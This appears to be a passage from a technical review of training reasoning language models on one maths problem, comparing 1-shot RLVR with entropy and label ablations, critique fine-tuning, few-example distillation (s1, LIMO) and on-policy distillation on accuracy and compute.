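The measurements fit this explanation. The policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100. Without the entropy loss, test performance improved little after step 150. Adding the entropy loss raised the average by 2.3 points, and increasing the temperature to 1.0 added another 0.8. None of this proves that the model learned anything from its mistakes on π1 that was useful for other problems, because a non-zero gradient can still be mostly noise.

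Although a single mistake has a large weight, the average signal is weak. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient's size scales with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct rollout. This factor is 0.5 when p is 50%, 0.1 at 99% and 0.03 at 99.9%. A weak signal would help explain why the late gain from π1 took more than 1,400 steps.

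Researchers tested whether a model can learn from its rare mistakes. They collected 2,147 MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts. Ordinary training on these problems raised its average score on five maths tests only from 40.6% to 40.7%. They then took one wrong attempt at each problem, cut it off at a point from which the model still reached the correct answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. This raised the average to 44.5%, slightly more than the 44.0% reached by training on the same number of new problems of medium difficulty.

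The second result supports the idea that mistakes on nearly solved problems are useful. The first is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' explanation, because ordinary training gained almost nothing from such problems. But the two set-ups differ. Kim and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per problem, not 1,024, so most groups would have contained no mistakes. They also used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation and so gives a rare mistake less weight.

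### Which part of the training objective matters

To find out what drives the gain from π1, Wang and colleagues switched parts of the training on and off, including weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every update. Each score below comes from the saved version of the model that did best on that test.

| Active parts | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 7.5% |
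| Policy gradient | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay | 71.4% | 16.3% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| Policy gradient, weight decay, KL, entropy | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Policy gradient, entropy | 75.6% | 17.1% |
| Weight decay, KL | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Entropy | 63.4% | 8.8% |

The policy gradient alone produces nearly all of the gain. Weight decay and the KL term make no clear difference, and the entropy loss adds 4.0 points on MATH500. That is a difference of 20 questions, and the paper elsewhere reports 74.0% for the same settings, so the exact size of the entropy effect is uncertain. Tripling the entropy coefficient gave 73.6%.

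The researchers ran this comparison partly to check whether grokking caused the gain. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training data but does badly on new examples until, after much more training, it suddenly starts to get them right. Regularisation such as weight decay strongly affects whether and when grokking happens. Since weight decay hardly matters for π1, they conclude that the gain has a different cause.

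The late gains are probably not grokking, but removing weight decay is a weak test of that. Training used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a weight decay coefficient of 0.01. In AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, each update shrinks the weights by the product of the two, or one part in 100 million. Over the 16,000 updates of a full run, the total shrinkage is less than 0.02%, so removing weight decay could hardly have changed anything. The timing of the gains is better evidence. A grokking model does badly on the test for a long time after it has mastered the training data, whereas this one had already reached 69.8% on MATH500 by step 60 and then improved slowly.

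### Raising entropy without any reward

The strangest result is in the last row of the table, where training with the entropy loss alone, without any information about which answers were right, raised MATH500 accuracy by more than 20 points within 20 steps. Wang and colleagues found smaller gains on two other models.

| Model | Steps | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 36.0% → 63.4% | 17.6% → 25.0% |
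| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 | 40.8% → 47.8% | 17.5% → 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 51.0% → 57.2% | 22.4% → 25.0% |

The gains do not last, because the unconstrained entropy loss soon makes the output random and the 1.5B model's test score falls to zero.

The researchers suspect that the early gain comes from better formatting, because 63.4% is close to what the format reward achieves, but they have not tested this. One possible mechanism is that the untrained model often gets stuck repeating a phrase, and a little more randomness helps it stop. That cannot explain Llama's gain of seven points, since Llama rarely repeats itself. Scores on the 2025 AIME fell on all three models, so there is little sign of better reasoning on hard problems.

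Lowering entropy can also raise scores. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that making a model more certain, using one problem without an answer, raises its scores within a few steps by as much as reinforcement learning on large datasets. Chen and colleagues, in their work on random rewards, found that lower entropy alone does not guarantee improvement. If briefly raising or lowering entropy can improve scores, the change probably brings out ability the model already had, and we can infer little from the gain about what the model learnt from the problem.

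A fixed entropy loss is also hard to tune. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, argues that no constant setting is stable. Too small an entropy bonus still lets the model become too certain, too large a bonus turns the output to noise, and the right amount changes during training. The run on π1 stayed useful for more than a thousand steps with one setting, but its output later became gibberish as entropy rose, which looks like the effect of too large a bonus.

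Entropy can also fall too low, which is a particular risk with little data. In *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that entropy was much lower when they trained on 32 examples than on about 1,000. They added 384 general-knowledge questions and a reward for answers whose entropy varied as it did on those questions. On coding tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 47.4% after training on the 32 examples, 49.5% with the general questions added and 53.4% with the entropy reward as well, compared with 51.0% after training on the full set. In medicine, the same method reached only 50.8%, compared with 56.7% for the full set. Controlling entropy can therefore improve the results of training on a few examples, but it does not always make up for the missing data.

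### Changing the stored answer

If π1 only helped the model with its format, or only served as a prompt for applying the entropy loss, its stored answer should hardly matter. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the answer.

| Stored answer to π1 | Does the model learn to give it? | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7 (correct) | Yes | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| 12.8 (original, slightly wrong) | Yes | 74.8% | 17.5% |
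| 4 (wrong but guessable) | Yes | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| An arbitrary large number | No | 64.4% | 9.6% |

The model never produces the arbitrary number, so only the other loss terms affect training, and the score is close to the 65.4% reached with those terms and no policy gradient.

Rewarding the answer 4 gives a MATH500 score 17.8 points lower than rewarding 12.8, because the untrained model sometimes answers 4. Those rollouts get a large advantage because successes are rare, and the model learns to answer 4 to a problem whose correct solution leads to 12.7. Rewarding 12.8 still reinforces a derivation that is sound up to the last step.

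This is some of the best evidence that the model learns from the content of π1, since the problem, the model and the loss terms are the same in every row. The results come from single runs, but a gap of 17.8 points is too large to attribute to sampling error. However, the model trained to answer 4 still finished 21 points above the untrained one.

### A solved problem as a check on exploration

Wang and colleagues conjecture that these results are connected by what they call implicit regularisation, in which the solved problem acts as a check on exploration. The entropy loss pushes the model to try new ways of writing solutions. The policy gradient penalises those that make it fail π1, while those that still give the right answer can persist. Some of these would also help on other problems.

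The conjecture is unproved and still needs a rigorous analysis. The label tests fit it, because checking against a wrong answer does harm. The weaker result from the shortened version of π1 also fits, because that version asks only for a cube root and so tests fewer steps. But a single final answer is a very loose check, because gibberish can still pass it. The conjecture also does not explain why the gibberish stayed confined to the training problem while useful habits spread to the tests. In Wu and colleagues' logic-puzzle runs, such habits spread only to puzzles of the same type. A more direct experiment would be to remove the reward for correct answers once the model has solved π1, keep the entropy loss, and see whether test scores still rise.

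### Eight problems and an early plateau

In a later study, *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found almost no improvement after saturation. They trained models on eight maths problems drawn at random across levels of difficulty, and counted training as saturated once the average reward reached 99% of its highest value.

| Model | Saturation step | MATH500 gain before saturation | Further gain after saturation |
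|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | −1.9 points |

The last column compares the best later score with the score at saturation, so Qwen gained at most 1.5 points after saturation. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models learn general skills while the training reward is still climbing, and that a model whose reward saturates quickly is mostly memorising answers. Llama needed at least 512 problems to generalise well.

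Llama's answers varied more than Qwen's, so a lack of variety does not explain why Llama saturated early. The difference lay in what the researchers call reasoning faithfulness, meaning how well the written steps support the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model graded each response 1 if the reasoning led to the answer, ½ if it had serious gaps and 0 if the answer did not follow from it, regardless of whether the answer was right. Among correct responses to the maths problems, a much smaller share of Llama's got the top grade than of Qwen's. Two other AI judges agreed substantially with o3, though the check covered only 16 outputs.

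To test whether faithfulness matters, they first trained the Llama base model on written-out reasoning for 43,500 problems, which made its reasoning more faithful. When they then trained it on eight problems, its reward took longer to saturate and its test scores improved. First training it on only the final solutions to the same 43,500 problems did not have this effect. The reasoning data could have helped in other ways, so the experiment does not show that faithfulness caused the improvement. But it suggests that varied answers are of little use for learning unless their reasoning is sound, a condition that the conjecture about exploration leaves out.

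The small gain that Rahman and colleagues found after saturation contradicts Wang and colleagues less than it seems to, because Rahman and colleagues used no entropy loss. Without one, Wang and colleagues' run on π1 also improved little after step 150. However, Rahman and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which should have made up for some of the missing variety.

Their runs were also much shorter, with one update per step and 496 updates in total. Of these, 194 updates, or about 99,000 rollouts, came after Qwen reached saturation. The late gain from π1 took about 11,500 updates and 1.5 million rollouts. Either the missing entropy loss or the early stop could explain the difference. Finding out which would require longer runs on the eight problems, with and without the entropy loss.

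Neither explanation accounts for Llama's results. Wang and colleagues trained it with the entropy loss, but its test scores began to fall before step 200 in almost every run. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B got worse after about 100 steps on π1 alone, though it improved for longer with four or 16 problems. The clearest evidence of a long rise after saturation comes from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model Wang and colleagues used to choose π1 and π13.

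## Comparison with supervised training on few examples

In RLVR, one example is a problem and a short answer, such as 12.8 for π1. The model has to work out its own solution, and it makes about two million attempts over 2,000 steps. In supervised distillation, one example is a problem with a full worked solution from a stronger model, and the student learns to reproduce that solution token by token. A thousand such examples carry far more outside information than π1 does, but learning from them takes far less computation. A comparison based only on the number of examples leaves out both differences, as well as any difference between the models before training.

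### A thousand worked solutions

Two studies from early 2025 made few-example distillation well known. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with solutions written by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They began with 59,029 questions, dropped those that either of two Qwen models could solve, and sampled the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU hours.

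| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| After training on 1,000 solutions | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| With budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% |

At test time, budget forcing blocks the marker that would end the model's reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its answer. This accounts for two of the 30 AIME problems, so training alone raised the score to 50.0%. Gemini itself scored 60.0%.

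An AI grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The choice of questions mattered more. Choosing 1,000 at random, only for length or only for variety led to much lower AIME scores, and training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000. More data can still help if it comes from another teacher. A 32B model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 solutions scored 72.6% on AIME.

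In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) also started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained it on 817 problems. They selected these from tens of millions of candidates, keeping problems that even strong reasoning models often failed, and used official solutions where available and other solutions otherwise. The trained model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. The paper compares these scores with the 6.5% and 59.2% of an earlier model trained on about 100 times as many examples. Those are not the starting model's scores, so the difference does not measure what the 817 examples added.

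Ye and colleagues explain their result by supposing that the base model already has the mathematical knowledge and needs only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. On this view, reinforcement learning is a compute-intensive search for the kind of solution that LIMO supplies directly. Wang and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning, likewise concluded that the reasoning ability was already in the base model.

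The s1 model's scores are not directly comparable with those of a 1.5B model trained on π1. The s1 model is about 20 times larger and had already learnt to follow instructions. Before this training it scored 84.0% on MATH500, ten points more than the 1.5B model scored after training, so it had much less to gain from learning to finish and box its answers. It could also write longer responses, using about 7,300 thinking tokens per question for its best AIME result, while the 1.5B model was limited to 3,072 tokens in total.

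Distillation on few examples may also suit large models better than small ones. Li, Zou and Liu (2025) found in *LIMR* that reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on all 8,523. After comparing it with supervised fine-tuning, they concluded that reinforcement learning on well-chosen data can be particularly effective for smaller models when data are limited.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

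A fairer comparison holds the problem and the student model fixed. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, Yubo Wang, Ping Nie and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge solutions to π1 and three other problems from the 1-shot RLVR work.

For each problem, ten open models wrote ten solutions each. Seven commercial models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, then checked each solution step by step, corrected any errors and judged it right or wrong, which produced 700 critiques. The researchers removed those they found incorrect or inconsistent, 43 for π1, and cut the rest to 600. The student model was trained to write the critique when given the problem and one of the solutions, but in the maths tests it had to solve new problems itself.

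As a control, they trained models with ordinary supervised learning on 600 correct solutions to π1 written by the same seven commercial models. The table shows average scores on the six maths tests. The RLVR column contains Wang and colleagues' GRPO results for π1.

| Model | Before training | Solutions to π1 | Solutions to 40,900 problems | Critiques on π1 | RLVR on π1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
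| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1% | 18.5% | 22.2% | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 22.9% | 28.9% | 42.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 15.4% | 16.5% | 21.7% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 25.8% | 36.0% | – |

Ordinary supervised training on one problem lowered every model's average score, while training on critiques of solutions to the same problem raised it by 4 to 15 points. Both methods used the same teachers and the same number of training texts, so the difference came from the form of the material. Variety among the solutions seems to be part of the reason, since the 7B student averaged only about 38% when all 100 solutions came from a single model.

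The supervised control may be weaker than it needs to be. Training on 600 correct solutions brought the 1.5B model to only 37.2% on MATH500, while reinforcement learning that rewarded any readable answer had brought it to 65%. Supervised training should be able to teach a model to finish its answers, but it apparently did not in this run.

Critique-trained models score about the same as RLVR models. Wang, Nie and colleagues report that their 1.5B model is one point behind RLVR, but they compared it with the weaker PPO run. It is 2.2 points behind the GRPO run. Their critique-trained 7B model leads by two points, entirely because of Minerva Math, where it scored 40.4% and the RLVR model 27.9%. Without that test, it averages 42.5% and the RLVR model 42.6%. The two groups also evaluated their models separately and got different MATH500 scores for the untrained 7B model, 58.6% and 51.0%, so a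 difference of two points means little.

The difference in computation is much larger. Critique training brought the 7B model above 75% on MATH500 in about five GPU hours, while 1-shot RLVR needed more than 120 to reach a similar level. The five hours don't include generating the training data, for which ten models wrote 100 solutions and seven models wrote 700 critiques, but these are far fewer than the rollouts in an RLVR run.

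Not all of the critiques were sound, either. In one printed in the paper, the teacher approves a solution to π1 that gives the cube root of 2048 as 12. To confirm it, the teacher calculates 1728 × 4 / 256 and gets 32, but the correct result is 27. Training seems to work despite such errors, as with the wrong solutions in s1 and the wrong label for π1.

Training on critiques of a single problem also worked outside mathematics. With a problem in causal understanding, it raised the 7B model's score on that task from 24.0% to 41.5%, compared with 27.5% after training on solutions. Results were mixed on models that were already strong at reasoning. 1-shot RLVR also gained little on the already tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, so both methods may mostly bring out ability that other training has not yet brought out.

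### A teacher that grades every token

On-policy distillation combines features of both approaches. The student writes its own answers, as in RLVR, but a teacher model grades every token, so the signal is much richer than a single mark for the final result. In September 2026, Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, tested it with one training problem. In its simplest form, the advantage of token y_i is

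A_i = log π_T(y_i | s) − log π_θ(y_i | s)

Here π_T is the teacher's probability for the token, π_θ is the student's, and the state s is the problem plus everything the student has written so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is log 4, or about +1.39, and training makes the token more likely. If the two probabilities are swapped, the advantage is about −1.39. The advantage doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right, so the problem doesn't need a stored answer.

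The student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Its teacher was JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B, a model of the same size and family that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Each step used 64 rollouts. After 300 steps on one problem, the student's average on MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 had risen from 59.1% to 68.5%, compared with 69.8% after training on about 17,000 problems. By step 1,000, the gap had widened, with averages of 68.4% for the single problem and 72.1% for the larger set.

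Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned much more from a single problem when a maths-trained version of itself acted as teacher. Its average score over MATH500 and AMC 2023 rose from 28.2% to 40.2%, whereas RLVR on π1 had added only 2.5 points on the same two tests. The teacher guided the model better than its own rare successes had under RLVR.

### How much ground one problem covers

Fu and colleagues attribute the result to the range of states that a single problem produces. Every token in a rollout creates a new state, so 64 rollouts yield tens of thousands of them. To measure this range, they sampled states from a run on the full dataset, represented each by the teacher's internal activations at that point, and grouped them into 200 clusters. State coverage is the share of these clusters that another run reaches. The runs in the table use the simple advantage given above, while the main runs averaged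 it over the student's 16 most likely tokens, so their scores differ slightly.

| Training problems | State coverage | Accuracy at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 66.9% |
| 4, varied | 79.8% | about 70% |
| 16, similar | 76.8% | 69.9% |
| 16, varied | 98.9% | 70.9% |
| About 17,000 | 100% | 70.8% |

So 16 varied problems matched the full dataset. But accuracy did not rise in proportion to coverage. Going from one problem to 16 similar ones added 5 points of coverage and 3 of accuracy, while going from similar to varied problems added 22 points of coverage and only 1 of accuracy. A better test kept the problem fixed and trained the student on 1, 4, 16 or 64 different rollouts, repeated to fill each batch. Accuracy rose with every increase, which supports the idea that varied answers to a single problem are useful.

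The 71.5% figure also depends on how many clusters the researchers divide the states into. It is 75.5% with 50 clusters and 56.4% with 500, although the ranking of one, four and 16 problems stays the same. A cluster counts as reached if at least one state falls into it, so the measure does not capture how often the student practises there.

The training input does not have to be a maths problem. An empty request followed by the marker that starts the model's thinking worked almost as well as the 17,000 problems, and so did a set of everyday chat requests, only 0.17% of which were about maths. Final accuracy differed by about a point. In this method, the prompt mainly starts the student's reasoning, and the student learns from the teacher.

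Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in On-Policy Distillation?*, used the same student and teacher and trained the student on each of 24 problems separately. The student scored 42.4% on the six maths tests before training and 53.7% after training on the full dataset. Training on a single problem raised its score to between 48.0% and 51.7%, and training on eight hard problems together raised it to 53.6%. Hard problems worked best, even though seven of the eight were problems that neither model solved in 16 attempts. A model trained with RLVR would learn almost nothing from such problems.

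Longer answers seem to explain the advantage of hard problems. In one pair, training on the hard problem gave a score 3.9 points higher than training on the easy one, but the difference shrank to 0.5 when the researchers cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens. Longer answers give the teacher more reasoning to grade, including the points where a model reconsiders.

Hou and colleagues also continued three of the runs to 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose for about 300 steps and then stayed level. They contrast this with supervised and reinforcement training on one example, which they say often leads to severe overfitting or worse performance. They cite Wang and colleagues for this claim and did not run the comparison themselves. The claim fits the student used here, which got worse after about 100 steps of RLVR on π1, but not Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose test scores held up even after its answers to π1 had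 turned to gibberish.

Scores from these studies are not directly comparable. Hou and colleagues measured the untrained student model at 82.6% on MATH500 with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Wang and colleagues set the limit at 8,192 and measured the same model at 71.0% before RLVR on π1 and 78.0% after it.

### State coverage and 1-shot RLVR

Fu and colleagues ran the two methods on the same problem and student. Over 1,000 steps, on-policy distillation gained more than twice as much as RLVR, and it stayed ahead when both methods generated the same number of tokens. Once the student solved the problem in nearly every rollout, RLVR had little training signal left, while the teacher could still correct the student's tokens. They did not measure state coverage for RLVR, so any claim that it also explains 1-shot RLVR is an inference.

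Part of the effect may come from RLVR training on the model's own rollouts, since many attempts at one problem could take the model through much of the reasoning that a large dataset would. This would help explain why the subject of the training problem matters so little, and why the shortened version of π1 did worse than the full problem. The entropy loss and a higher sampling temperature should both widen the range of reasoning in these attempts, and both raised test scores.

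But the model learns less from each state it reaches in RLVR than in on-policy distillation. The teacher provides a separate signal for each token, while GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, which is often zero. Rewarding the answer 4 to π1 worked much less well than rewarding 12.8, so the result depends on which answer is rewarded as well as which states the model reaches. The model also produced plenty of reasoning on π1207 and π1208, but training on them added little because almost none of that reasoning earned a reward. Wide coverage may therefore be necessary for 1-shot RLVR, but it is not sufficient.

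State coverage also poorly explains late gains. The distillation run on one problem reached 65.9% of the clusters by step 100 and added only 5.6 points in the next 200 steps. Fu and colleagues attribute the long training to slow learning. Between steps 30 and 300, the gap between student and teacher shrank by about 80% whether they used one problem or 17,000, and successive updates closed smaller shares of the remaining gap. Even with 64 fixed rollouts, the student improved for about 200 steps. The late gains from π1 could also come from slow learning on familiar states, but they nearly vanished without the entropy loss, which suggests that new variety mattered there.

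Wang and colleagues' single-problem runs offer a way to test the idea. If coverage matters, training on π1 or π13 should lead the model through more kinds of states than training on π4 or π11, which produced little improvement beyond formatting.

### Information and computation

The methods differ most in the outside input they need. For π1, RLVR needs only a problem and a three-digit answer, while the critique set for the same problem contains about 370,000 tokens of teachers' text. In 300 steps of on-policy distillation, the student generates 19,200 rollouts of up to 7,168 tokens, and the teacher grades all of them. That is about 1% of the rollouts in a full run of 1-shot RLVR, but the teacher gained its skill from earlier reinforcement learning, which is not included when the method is described as training on one problem. Only RLVR works without a stronger model, but it needs more computation.

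The gains below come from different models and tests, so they do not rank the methods.

| Method and student | Examples | Outside information | Training computation | Gain | Long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-shot RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 problem | Short answer | About 2 million rollouts (over 120 GPU hours for a 7B model) | 17.6% to 35.7%, six tests | Gibberish on the training problem while test scores hold; another student declines after about 100 steps |
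| Supervised training on one problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 problem | 600 correct solutions | Not reported | 27.3% to 22.9%, six tests | Not tested; average already below the start |
| Critique fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 problem | 600 critiques | About 5 GPU hours | 27.3% to 42.2%, six tests | Not tested |
| Supervised distillation (s1), Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 problems | 1,000 worked solutions | About 7 GPU hours | 26.7% to 50.0%, AIME 2024 | Not tested |
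| On-policy distillation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 problem, no answer | Teacher's grade for every token | 19,200 rollouts | 59.1% to 68.5%, three tests | Levels off after about 300 steps, stable to 2,000 |
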